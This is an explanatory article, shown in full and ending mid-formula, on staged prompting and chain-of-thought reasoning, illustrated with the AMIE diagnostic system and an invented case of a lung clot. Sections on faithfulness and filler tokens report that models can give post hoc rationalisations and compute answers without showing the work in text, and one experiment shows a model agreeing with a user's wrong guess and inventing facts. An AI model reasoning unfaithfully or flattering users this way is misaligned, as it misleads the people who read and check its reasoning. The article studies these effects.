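# Staged prompting of language models: how step-by-step reasoning improves answers and where it misleads

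## What staged prompting is

In staged prompting, a developer splits a problem into a fixed series of requests to a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Ordinary software passes the output of each request on to the next. In medical diagnosis, the field where researchers have documented the method best, the first request might ask for a summary of the patient's symptoms and a ranked list of possible causes, the second for a reply to the patient, and the third for corrections to that reply. Other names for the method are prompt chaining and "chain-of-reasoning". Developers use it because answers often improve and because it leaves written steps that a person can check.

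### Calls, prompts, tokens and context

A language model continues text one token at a time. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. For every token in its vocabulary, the model computes the probability that this token comes next, given all the tokens before it: P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). The surrounding software uses those probabilities to pick one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. *AI Chains* (Wu, Terry and Cai, 2021) gives the example of "I went to the", which a model might continue with "coffee shop".

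The prompt is the text someone gives the model to continue. It can be an instruction, or a few worked examples followed by an unfinished one. The context is all the text the model can read when it writes its next token, including the prompt and whatever the model has already written. The model's own sentences therefore influence its later ones in the same way as the user's do. If the model writes in its third line that a patient has no fever, that statement is in the context when it writes the tenth line, even if the statement is false.

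A call is one request to the model. The model takes in text, returns text, and keeps nothing afterwards. Chatbots seem to remember a conversation because the software resends the earlier messages with each new one. Similarly, in staged prompting, the third call can use the conclusion from the first call only if the software copies it into the third prompt.

### Three kinds of step-by-step reasoning

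People use "step-by-step reasoning" for three arrangements that are easy to confuse.

A chain of thought is reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, in the same call. The model determines the number and content of the steps, and each step shares a context with all the text before it.

In staged prompting, the developer chooses the steps. Each call has its own instruction and context, and the series of calls is named a chain. Between calls, software or a person can check, store, correct or trim the intermediate text, which isn't possible in the middle of an ordinary chain of thought.

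A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought without being told to, because its developers trained it to. OpenAI released a preview of an early one, o1, in September 2024. The reasoning happens within a single call, so a developer can still build a chain out of calls to a reasoning model, and some of the newest medical systems are built this way.

### Where the method came from

Prompt chaining is slightly older than chain-of-thought prompting. In October 2021 Wu and colleagues defined chaining as breaking a task into steps, where a separate run of the model completes each step and the output of one or more steps serves as input to the next. In their example, the model had to rewrite blunt feedback on a presentation in a friendlier tone, with suggestions for each of three problems. A single call produced an impersonal paragraph that lacked concrete suggestions for all three. The result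 was noticeably better when a three-step chain split the feedback into separate problems, brainstormed suggestions for each, and then composed the paragraph. In a study, 20 participants worked both with and without chaining, and their results were better with it about 82% of the time. The participants could also edit the intermediate text, so their edits may account for some of the improvement.

In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained models to write intermediate results into a "scratchpad" before answering. To add 29 + 57, the model first writes that 9 + 7 gives 6 and carries 1, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, and then the answer, 86. On a polynomial evaluation test, a model got 31.8% right when trained to answer directly and 50.7% when trained with scratchpads.

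In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) then got models to write out their steps without extra training, by putting eight worked problems in the prompt. In one, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. A standard prompt would give only the answer, 11, while theirs first shows that two cans of three make six and that five plus six is 11. With such examples, the largest models more than doubled their scores on GSM8K, a collection of math word problems.

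A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that the worked examples were not essential. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised a GPT-3 model's score on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%, but did not improve results on commonsense questions. Their procedure chains two calls. The first generates the reasoning, and the second takes the question and that reasoning, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and returns the answer.

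In least-to-most prompting, a model first breaks a problem into easier subproblems and then solves them in order, with each new prompt including the earlier questions and answers. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) tested the method on SCAN, a benchmark in which models translate commands such as "look thrice after jump" into sequences of actions. When the test commands needed longer sequences than the examples did, least-to-most prompting got 99.7% right and chain-of-thought prompting got 16.2%. Both methods had the same examples of how to translate a command, so the difference comes from the decomposition. For mathematical word problems, however, Zhou and colleagues put both stages into a single prompt, so the distinction between a chain of thought and a chain of calls is partly a matter of engineering convenience.

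### AMIE's three calls

The clearest published example of staged prompting is AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a Google research system that interviews patients by text chat and works towards a diagnosis. Tu, Palepu and colleagues built the first version by further training PaLM 2, a general language model, on medical questions, summaries of patient notes, and real and simulated consultations (*Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI*, 2024). The system makes three calls to the model before it replies to each patient message.

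The first call receives the conversation so far. Its instruction asks for four things:

- a summary of the symptoms the patient has and does not have, with relevant history and demographic details;
- a differential, which is a ranked list of the explanations that could account for the evidence;
- the gaps, meaning missing information that could change that ranking;
- an assessment of how confident the differential is and how urgent the case looks.

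The second call receives the conversation and the first call's output. It drafts a reply to the patient's last message, with further questions to fill gaps in the information. If the case looks dangerous, the draft recommends immediate action, such as a visit to an emergency room. If the information already supports a confident diagnosis, the draft presents the differential.

The third call receives the conversation and the earlier outputs, and revises the draft against set criteria. Most of the criteria concern facts and form. The reply should contain no errors about the patient and no needless repetition, show empathy, and have a clear layout. None of the criteria involves reconsidering the diagnosis. The prompts for a later version, printed in the supplement to *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, limit this step to minor edits and forbid new clinical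 recommendations.

*Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) reported that AMIE's differential diagnoses were more accurate than those of 20 primary care physicians in a trial with patient actors. That result comes from the whole system, including its medical training, so it cannot by itself show what the three calls contribute.

### What later versions store between turns

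In the 2024 design, the first call rereads the conversation at every turn and writes a new summary and differential. In *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*, Palepu, Liévin and colleagues (2025) instead gave the system a stored state that lasts through a conversation and across several visits. This state holds the current summary of the patient, the current differential and a management plan (the tests and treatments to arrange).

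Separate calls update these fields in the background. The summary call receives the old summary and the conversation, with instructions to change nothing if the patient has said nothing new and to invent no details. The differential call receives the conversation, the summary and the existing differential, and returns one probable diagnosis followed by alternatives in order of likelihood. A second component produces the management plan by looking up clinical guidelines, drafting four plans and merging them. Because the analysis is now stored elsewhere, the first of the three calls instead plans what to ask, what to answer, and whether to end the visit.

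Later versions changed what the state holds and how the system uses it. *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (Saab, Freyberg and colleagues, 2025) added a prioritised list of gaps to the patient's profile and a call that decides whether the system has enough information to stop asking questions. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tried a version with real patients that stores a summary, a differential diagnosis, the gaps and a draft management plan. This version runs a reasoning model inside a staged procedure, using Gemini 2.5 Pro with its "thinking" mode on and no special medical training.

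*Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest version, which holds consultations by video. One component talks to the patient with little delay while another, the Planner, maintains the summary, differential diagnosis, plan and a list of things still to ask or do. The Planner runs at most once every ten seconds of dialogue, so the spoken reply can rely on slightly outdated information. The designers instructed the talking component to handle such mismatches.

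A stored state resembles the scratchpad of 2021. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a scratchpad as a workspace in which later steps reuse earlier results, and notes that neither scratchpads nor chains of thought maintain alternative candidates. By contrast, a stored differential keeps the second and third explanations on the page, where later calls can promote them.

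### An invented case: sudden breathlessness

Suppose a 68-year-old woman writes to a system like AMIE. She became short of breath quite suddenly two hours ago, and it is worse when she lies flat. She has had a cough for two days and feels warm, but has not taken her temperature. She has no chest pain. She had a heart attack four years ago.

Three explanations fit. The old heart attack and the trouble lying flat suggest heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly and fluid backs up into the lungs. A clot in the lung, or pulmonary embolism, usually forms in a leg vein and travels there, and often causes sudden breathlessness. Pneumonia, a lung infection, would explain the cough and the warmth.

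The woman has left out two facts because nobody has asked about them. She had a bowel operation three weeks ago and has been in bed for much of the time since, and her left calf is swollen and sore. A hospital scan will later show a clot in her lung.

With the three calls of the 2024 design, her first message would go through the system roughly like this:

| Call | What it receives | What it returns |
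|---|---|---|
| 1. Analyse | The conversation; an instruction to summarise, rank the causes, list gaps and rate confidence | **Summary:** woman, 68; sudden breathlessness for two hours, worse lying flat; cough for two days; feels warm; no chest pain; heart attack four years ago. **Differential:** heart failure, pneumonia, clot in the lung. **Gaps:** any recent operation or long spell in bed; swelling in one leg or both; temperature. **Confidence:** low. **Urgency:** high. |
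| 2. Draft | The conversation; the output of call 1; an instruction to reply and ask about the gaps | A message that asks about recent operations, time in bed, swollen legs and whether she has a cough, and then tells her to call an ambulance |
| 3. Revise | The conversation; the outputs of calls 1 and 2; the criteria for a good reply | The same message with the ambulance first and without the question about the cough, which she had already answered |

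While she waits for the ambulance, the woman mentions the operation, the weeks in bed and the calf. A system with a stored state would now add these facts to the summary and reorder the differential to put a clot in the lung first, then heart failure, then pneumonia. Swelling in one leg suggests a clot there, whereas heart failure tends to swell both. The system would keep her temperature on its list of missing information and add whether she takes blood-thinning tablets. It would change the draft plan to urgent hospital assessment with a scan of the arteries in the lungs.

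The useful question about her legs came from the list of gaps in call 1. If the software had not copied that list into call 2, the model might still have asked about her legs, but nothing in its prompt would have suggested the question.

### Correct, plausible and faithful reasoning

Each call in the breathlessness case produces text that looks like an account of how the system reached its conclusion. Such an account can be good in three different ways.

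Reasoning is correct when its facts are true and its conclusions follow from them. This is separate from whether the final answer is right. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought that led to correct answers and found two that used faulty reasoning and reached the right number by coincidence. Of 50 chains that led to wrong answers, 46% were correct except for a minor mistake, such as an arithmetic error or a missing step.

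Reasoning is plausible when it convinces a reader. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) associates plausibility with explanations that are coherent and resemble human thinking, and warns that people may rely too much on such explanations even when the explanations are wrong. Models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so they easily produce convincing explanations.

Reasoning is faithful when it correctly shows what produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) requires a faithful explanation to identify all the causally important factors and correctly describe how they combined to guide the decision. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes faithful reasoning as a path along which information travels from the prompt through the written reasoning to the answer. When reasoning is unfaithful, some of that information bypasses it, and the reasoning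 may be a post hoc rationalisation, text that justifies an answer already settled by something else. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes this from another common meaning of the word, faithfulness to the input. For example, a summary can match what a patient said without having influenced the diagnosis.

The breathlessness case shows how each quality can occur without the other two. Suppose the woman adds that her son, a nurse, thinks she has a clot, and this remark alone determines the model's answer. The written reasoning leaves out his remark and lists the operation, the weeks in bed and the swollen calf in abbreviations that she finds confusing and unconvincing. Every inference is sound, so the reasoning is correct, but it is neither plausible to her nor faithful.

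Suppose the model answers "heart failure" only because an example in its prompt happened to end with that diagnosis. It writes a fluent paragraph about the patient's old heart attack and presents her single swollen calf as a typical sign of heart failure. She may well believe this explanation, but the medicine is wrong and the paragraph leaves out the example that determined the answer.

Faithful reasoning can also be poor. A model might write that it ranked pneumonia first because the patient mentioned her cough before anything else. That is a bad medical reason, but if the order of her sentences did determine the answer, the explanation is accurate, and a developer who reads it learns what to fix.

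Real data also give little reason to treat faithfulness as a stand-in for accuracy. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) compared measures of unfaithfulness with whether answers were right and found no consistently clear association across datasets and models. Faithfulness is also the hardest of the three to check. A doctor can test the reasoning against medical facts, and readers can report whether it convinces them, but nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Researchers have to use indirect tests, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that these tests rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions from one task or model to another.

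## Why writing intermediate steps can improve an answer

Writing out steps often improves a model's answer, even though it adds no new information about the problem, since the model computes every word from text it already has. Researchers have three main explanations: writing steps allows a longer calculation, connects facts that rarely appear together in the training data, and lets the model reach an answer in several ways, which software can sample and compare. The explanations are compatible, but they predict gains on different tasks.

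### A longer calculation

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer first gathers information from the tokens so far, an operation called attention, and then does further calculation at each position. A layer can use only what the layers below it have produced, so the number of layers roughly limits how many calculations the model can do in sequence, each depending on the one before. A longer question gives the model more positions to calculate at, but no more layers.

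Writing a token gets around this limit. The model turns the result of one pass into text, and the next pass reads that text at the bottom layer and processes it through every layer again. If a model with L layers writes T tokens before the answer, a sequence of dependent calculations can pass through roughly L × (T + 1) layers instead of L. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) call this the transformer's effective depth in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*.

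Suppose five cups stand in a row with a ball under the third. Someone swaps the cups at positions 1 and 3, then 2 and 5, then 1 and 4, then 4 and 5, then 2 and 3. The swaps leave the ball at positions 1, 1, 4, 5 and 5 in turn. A model that writes down each position can find the next one by a simple lookup, using only the latest position and the next swap, while a model that answers at once has to fit all the swaps into a single pass.

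The model could take a shortcut by combining the swaps in pairs, then combining the pairs, and so on, which would reduce 1,000 swaps to about ten rounds. But the number of rounds still grows with the number of swaps, while the number of layers stays the same.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained small transformers on a harder version of this game, in which each move can rearrange all five items. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, no better than picking one of five at random. Models that wrote the arrangement after each move did well even with few layers. For a third group, the researchers used the intermediate arrangements as extra training targets but did not let the models write them before answering. Those models also did poorly, so the extra information in training cannot explain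 the gain.

### What the proofs establish

A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems that split into many small calculations done in parallel. If it writes enough intermediate steps first, it can solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable time.

The precise versions use complexity classes, which group problems by the resources needed to solve them as the input length n grows. TC⁰ contains the problems that fixed-depth circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates can solve with at most polynomially many gates in n. In NC¹ each gate has at most two inputs, but the depth may grow with log n. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. The cup game with arbitrarily many moves is among the hardest problems in NC¹.

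Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how a transformer's power depends on the number of tokens it writes before answering:

| Tokens written before the answer | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ (an earlier result) |
| About log n | Only problems that need very little memory, growing with log n |
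| About n | Everything a finite-state machine can do, including the cup game |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

These results follow from a general pair of bounds. If CoT(t(n)) stands for the problems a transformer can solve with t(n) written tokens, then

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n).

The left side means that a transformer can simulate t steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing t tokens. The right side means that the transformer can do no more than a machine whose memory is about as large as the text the transformer writes. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete reasoning problem for which a logarithmic number of steps would help, so by this measure a few words of reasoning about a very long input add little.

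Feng and colleagues studied evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations, both modulo a fixed prime. They proved that no transformer with a fixed number of layers can answer either task directly at every length unless its width grows faster than any polynomial. But a transformer of constant width can write out the full solution with five layers for arithmetic and four for equations. Li and colleagues proved more generally that a transformer can simulate any circuit with T gates by writing T tokens. Each token records the output of one gate, which later passes can use.

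The negative results for the cup game, arithmetic and equations depend on the standard conjecture that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different. The positive results are constructions in which the researchers choose the model's weights themselves, so ordinary training may not find such weights. Merrill and Sabharwal also idealise how attention works. The limits concern inputs of unbounded length, so a developer cannot use them to predict the length at which a given model will fail. Current models have far more layers than tracking five swaps requires. A typical diagnosis involves far fewer dependent steps than these problems do, so the theorems probably explain more of the gain in arithmetic than in medicine.

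### Facts seldom seen together

A second explanation concerns the training data. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) uses the example question "What is the climate of France's capital?" Wikipedia's page on France names the capital, and its page on Paris describes the climate, but pages about countries rarely describe the climate of the capital. A model that first writes "the capital of France is Paris" can then use two connections that appear often in its training data instead of one that rarely appears.

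In symbols, A is what the model has been told, C is what it has to predict and B is something in between. If B carries all of A's influence on C, then

P(C | A) = Σ_B P(C | B) P(B | A).

A model can estimate both terms on the right well even if its training data never showed A and C together.

To test this idea, Prystawski and colleagues built ten random networks of 100 yes-or-no variables, in which some variables influence others. For each network, they trained a small transformer on a million samples. Each sample gave values only for variables close together in the network. They also chose 25 pairs of strongly related variables and made sure no sample contained both members of a pair. They then gave the model the value of one member and asked for the probability of the other's value.

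Direct answers were poor and tended towards the rate at which the target variable was true overall, as if there were no clue. When the model first generated intermediate variables that it chose itself, its estimates were much closer to the truth, and almost as good as when the researchers supplied the ideal ones. Irrelevant intermediate variables did not help.

The benefit of intermediate steps depended on the training data. When each sample showed nearly all the variables, steps made little difference. When the researchers drew the neighbourhoods from the wrong network, the variables in a sample had little influence on each other, so the model had no reliable relationships to reason through. Steps were also unnecessary for pairs that had appeared together in the locally structured training data, because direct answers were already nearly perfect.

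A theorem for the simplest case, a chain of variables in which the model sees only neighbouring pairs, explains the result. The model is trained both to fit the data and to favour equal probabilities for all k possible values. For a pair the model has never seen, only the second aim applies, so its direct estimate is 1/k. The estimate through intermediate variables is λp + (1 − λ)/k, where p is the true probability and λ lies between 0 and 1. Its error is 1 − λ times the error of the direct estimate.

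This experiment is far removed from medicine, but it suggests when written steps might improve a diagnosis. Medical texts often mention operations and blood clots together, so a model probably needs no written step to connect them. Written steps are more likely to help when a rare drug effect causes a symptom only through a second condition. Prystawski and colleagues caution that their findings apply best to prompts without worked examples, where the model has to find its own steps.

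### Many possible reasoning texts

A model could write many different reasoning texts for the same question. If q is the question, a an answer and z a reasoning text, then the probability of the answer is

p(a | q) = Σ_z p(z | q) p(a | q, z).

The sum covers every text z that the model could write, but in a single call the software samples only one, and the model answers with that text in its context.

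Take the woman with sudden breathlessness after she has mentioned her operation and her swollen calf. Suppose that the model could write only four reasoning texts and that each always leads to the same answer. The probabilities here are invented:

| Reasoning starts from | Probability of this text | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Her old heart attack | 0.40 | Heart failure |
| Her recent operation | 0.25 | Clot in the lung |
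| Her swollen calf | 0.20 | Clot in the lung |
| The sudden onset | 0.15 | Clot in the lung |

Over all four texts, a clot has a probability of 0.60 and heart failure 0.40. But the most probable text leads to heart failure, so software that always picks that text is always wrong. Software that samples one text according to the texts' probabilities gets the right answer 60% of the time.

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced a simple way to recover some of what is lost by using only one sample. The software samples many reasoning texts and takes the most common final answer. The share of samples that end in a given answer estimates the sum above. In the example, a vote over five samples is right about 68% of the time, and a vote over 25 about 85%. In the paper's experiments, this method beat ordinary chain-of-thought prompting on all four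 language models and on every task. Prystawski and colleagues saw a similar effect in their networks, where estimates from a few samples had large errors that shrank quickly as they averaged more samples.

Voting selects the answer the model gives most often, which may be wrong. If the probability that each response correctly answers "clot" were 0.40 instead of 0.60, five votes would be right only 32% of the time and 25 votes only 15%. Voting also multiplies the computation and requires answers that software can match. Matching is easy with numbers but harder with differentials, since two lists can contain the same diagnoses in different words or order.

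### When meaningless tokens help

Extra tokens can also help regardless of their content. The model does more computation at each one, and its computation at later tokens can use the resulting internal activations. To isolate this effect, researchers replace the reasoning with filler tokens, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 100.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, tested a small transformer on a puzzle called 3SUM. The input is a list of digit groups such as 05, 75, 22 and 13, and the question is whether any three of them have column sums that all end in zero. Here the answer is yes, because 75, 22 and 13 give 7 + 2 + 1 = 10 and 5 + 2 + 3 = 10. The model failed when it had to answer at once, but reached 100% with dots before the answer. It can add one pair of inputs at each dot, doing all these additions at the same time, and then check in the next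 layer whether a third input completes the sum.

The dots worked only after training that also included examples with the pair sums written out. Training on reasoning in which later steps depended on earlier ones did not teach the model to use dots. Pfau and colleagues also noted earlier findings that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler on standard tests.

Filler tokens let a model do more calculations in parallel but not in sequence. Each one is the same dot whatever the model has just calculated, so it can't carry a result back to the bottom layer as text. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) proved that such tokens let some transformers solve problems they otherwise could not. But *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) showed that transformers of fixed depth with a polynomial number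 of filler tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰. If the standard conjecture holds, such a transformer can't follow the cups through arbitrarily many moves. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) found that such results hold across many variations in design, and that depth and numerical precision matter most.

Newer models do benefit from filler without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) asked models questions such as the sum of the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, and didn't allow written reasoning. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 54% to 72% on a task that required recalling one fact and adding a number, and from 31% to 61% on systems of equations. Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, improved from 31% to 46% on the equations with its reasoning switched off. Filler placed before the question did not help.

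Brauer and colleagues then read the model's internal values at the filler positions. For sums of two recalled facts, they found both numbers there, followed by the total just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, the two numbers were usually still there but the total was missing. They also replaced the internal values at the dots with values from another question. In the equations task, this changed the answer about 35% of the time, although the model gave the other question's exact answer in only 6% of cases. The answers therefore depended partly on a calculation that did not appear in the text.

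Other gains from filler have a different cause. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models and found gains of up to 13 percentage points, depending on the model, the task and the kind of filler. Every kind of filler helped Qwen3-235B count variables in computer code, but none helped it with multi-step arithmetic. In one multiplication test, the gain remained when the researchers blocked attention from the filler positions to the question. The filler cannot have held any working for that question, so the researchers suggest that it changed how attention was distributed or shifted the positions of other tokens.

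A gain in accuracy therefore does not prove that the model used the content of its written steps. If a diagnostic system does better after it writes a summary, either the summary's content or the extra token positions may have helped. The extra positions probably don't account for the whole benefit, since Baherwani and colleagues found that filler could not match an ordinary chain of thought. To separate the two effects, researchers have to change the words and see whether the answer changes.

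### Which tasks gain and which lose

Writing intermediate steps helps most with the kind of problems the theorems describe. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) combined published results with new tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. Chain-of-thought prompting helped substantially with mathematics and logic, and much less with other tasks. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, answering directly was almost as accurate as reasoning first, unless the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. Even on symbolic problems, ordinary software built to solve them did better than written reasoning.

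Models do worse on some tasks when they write out intermediate steps. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) adapted for models six tasks from psychology in which people do worse when they put their thinking into words. On three of the tasks, models usually did worse too.

In the first, the model saw 15 strings of letters that followed a hidden pattern and had to decide whether a new string fitted. A chain of thought cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 87.5% to 64.4%. Guessing would get 50%. A chain of thought did not significantly change Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy. On a smaller set of the same problems, the reasoning model o1-preview got 57.7%, compared with 94% for GPT-4o without reasoning. These are different models, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap.

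In another task, models had to find the same person's face among five pictures. All six models scored lower when they reasoned first, though the drop was not statistically significant for one of them. This is likely because the small differences between similar faces are hard to describe in words.

The third task is closer to diagnosis because it involves a rule with exceptions, which are common in medicine, though none of these tasks was medical. Models had to learn labels for ten vehicles over repeated rounds of feedback. One feature predicted the label 80% of the time, while the licence plate identified each vehicle exactly. GPT-4o needed 2.9 rounds on average when it answered directly and 12.5 when it reasoned first. With reasoning, it got stuck at about eight correct out of ten, which is what the 80% rule would achieve. It seems to have followed that rule even though its context contained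 the correct label for every exception. A strong instruction to match licence plates removed this disadvantage, so the problem was the kind of reasoning the model used by default.

Results on the other three tasks were mixed. Reasoning raised GPT-4o's scores by about 40 points on two sets of logic problems but lowered those of Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro on the same sets. It made no clear difference on a puzzle about tilting glasses of water, and it mostly helped with choosing between apartments described by 80 features each. Liu and colleagues had expected reasoning to be less likely to hurt on these three tasks. Since all six tasks come from research on when thinking makes people do worse, the results do not show how often reasoning hurts models in general.

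Both papers tested models from 2024 or earlier, several generations ago, but more recent tests still find that reasoning sometimes makes answers worse. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, found that extended thinking helped with questions about what people mean in social situations, where the literal reading is wrong. It hurt on some questions about everyday physics and ambiguous wording, where the model sometimes started with the right answer and reasoned its way to a wrong one. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy often rises and then falls as the reasoning gets longer. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites other research that found the best length gets shorter as models become more capable.

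*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested reasoning models on questions about what other people believe or intend, and found that longer reasoning went with more failures. Hard questions could cause both, but limiting the reasoning reduced the failures, which is some evidence that length itself does damage. The models often worked backwards from the multiple-choice options to justify one of them. They did better when they had to reach their own answer before matching it to an option.

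## Summarising the evidence

The first stage of a diagnostic chain takes evidence as raw text, such as a doctor's notes or a chat with a patient, and rewrites the same facts in a fixed layout. In later versions of AMIE, this stage is a separate model call.

For the woman with sudden breathlessness, once she has mentioned her operation and her calf, the output might look like this:

| Field | Content |
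|---|---|
| Findings present | Breathlessness, worse lying flat; cough; feels warm; left calf swollen and sore |
| Findings absent | Chest pain |
| History | Heart attack; bowel operation; mostly in bed since the operation |
| Time course | Heart attack four years ago, operation three weeks ago, cough for two days, sudden breathlessness two hours ago |

Fever appears in neither of the first two rows because she has not taken her temperature. A good summary distinguishes "no fever", which is evidence against pneumonia, from "temperature not taken", which means the information is missing.

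### Why a summary can help

Patients mention things in the order they come to mind. This woman starts with her breathing and her heart, and mentions the operation and the calf only while she waits for the ambulance. The summary puts the operation, the weeks in bed, the swollen calf and the sudden onset within a few lines of each other, and together they suggest a clot. A model can connect distant parts of a conversation without a summary, but it then has to find the facts and weigh them in the same call.

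A row for absent findings also makes the model look for them. People seldom list the symptoms they don't have, and a single "no" is easy to overlook in a long conversation, though it can distinguish two diseases that otherwise look alike.

The third possible benefit is that a summary can leave out irrelevant or misleading text, which could otherwise influence the answer from a later call.

### System 2 Attention

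Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023), in *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, tested this third benefit outside medicine. Their method makes two calls. The first receives the user's text x and rewrites it as x′, without the opinions or irrelevant sentences. The second receives x′ in place of x and writes the answer y:

x′ ~ LLM(rewriting instruction, x), then y ~ LLM(x′).

One experiment used trivia questions with a hesitant opinion attached. In one, the user asks which American actor performs with the band Dogstar and adds that it might be Johnny Depp. LLaMA-2-70B-chat, a Meta model from 2023, agreed and made up a history for Depp in the band. When a first call to the model rewrote the prompt to remove the guess, the model correctly answered Keanu Reeves. Over 200 prompts, accuracy was 62.8% with the opinions in place, 80.3% after rewriting, and 82.0% when the opinions were left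 out from the start.

They also tried mathematical word problems with one irrelevant sentence on the same topic, such as the number of books someone owns in a problem about candy. Rewriting raised accuracy from 51.7% to 61.3%.

Simpler remedies were less effective. An instruction to answer without bias brought the trivia score to 71.7%, and "Let's think step by step" made it worse. When the second call included the original text as well as the rewritten version, the opinion was still in the prompt and the model sometimes followed it. Accuracy was 74.5%, about six points lower than with the rewritten version alone.

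These results come from a model that is now three years old, and newer ones may be harder to distract. The method also removes correct suggestions as readily as wrong ones, so the model no longer benefits when the user is right. This drawback mostly doesn't show up with trivia questions, but it matters in medicine, where an opinion such as "my son is a nurse and thinks it's a clot" is also evidence.

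### A test on radiology cases

Sonoda, Kurokawa and colleagues (2024), in *Structured clinical reasoning prompt enhances LLM’s diagnostic capabilities*, tested a summary stage on 322 quiz cases that the journal *Radiology* published between 1998 and 2023. They gave the text of each case to one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The summary prompt asked for concise bullet points under twelve headings, including past illnesses, medications, symptoms, laboratory results and imaging findings. If the case had nothing for a heading, the model had to write "No information provided." A second prompt asked for a step-by-step diagnosis with two alternatives. In the baseline arm, the model received only the original text and reasoned step by step. In the two-step arm, it received the original text and the summary, and in the third arm, it received only that summary. Two radiologists judged the answers.

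| What the model had when it diagnosed | First diagnosis correct | Correct diagnosis among the first three |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 182 (56.5%) | 214 (66.5%) |
| Original text and summary | 195 (60.6%) | 227 (70.5%) |
| Summary alone | 181 (56.2%) | 211 (65.5%) |

Adding the summary corrected 27 first diagnoses that the baseline got wrong but introduced errors in 14 that the baseline got right. Sonoda and colleagues report a borderline p = 0.042 for this difference, and the same test gives about 0.06 with the usual correction for small counts. The evidence is stronger for the first three diagnoses, where adding the summary gained 18 cases and lost 5.

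The third arm is the most informative, because its correct answers were for different cases from the baseline's, although the totals were almost the same (181 and 182). Answers based on the summary alone were right in 24 cases that the baseline missed and wrong in 25 that the baseline got right with the original text. Some of these differences are probably chance, because the same model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs. Still, this is the pattern one would expect if summarising helped in some cases and lost something important in about as many others.

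The second and third arms had the same summary, so comparing them isolates the effect of the original text. Restoring the original corrected 30 first diagnoses and made 16 correct ones wrong. Sonoda and colleagues suggest that the summary may have missed something in the original, or that the model may benefit from seeing the case presented in two ways. A fourth arm with the original text printed twice would have helped to separate these explanations.

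One case shows how the arms could differ. The patient had brain lesions and a history of a rash that doctors had diagnosed as acute neutrophilic dermatosis, also known as Sweet's syndrome. The correct answer was neuro-Sweet syndrome, in which that disease affects the nervous system. The baseline mistook the rash for a different one and answered neuro-Behçet's disease, which can look similar. With the summary alone, the model gave the same wrong answer and described the rash as consistent with Behçet's. With both texts, it answered correctly and ranked Behçet's lower because the patient had no mouth or genital ulcers. The baseline answer did not mention the absence of ulcers.

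In Weston and Sukhbaatar's experiment, by contrast, keeping the original text lowered accuracy, probably because the texts were different. Their prompts contained planted distractions, so a rewrite could remove a lot of harmful text while losing little useful information. Editors at *Radiology* had already trimmed the quiz cases, so nearly every sentence mattered. A real conversation with a patient falls somewhere in between, and neither experiment tested one.

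### Why a later call cannot recover a lost finding

Suppose the summary call leaves out the woman's swollen calf, perhaps because she mentioned it in passing. If the next call receives only the summary, it can't recover that detail. It might suggest, from general medical knowledge, that a patient like her could have a swollen calf, but it would suggest the same for a patient whose legs were normal.

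This is a mathematical limit. Let X be the original text, S a summary written from X alone, and D the true diagnosis. For any text T, the best accuracy that an ideal reader could achieve is

A(T) = Σₜ max_d P(D = d, T = t).

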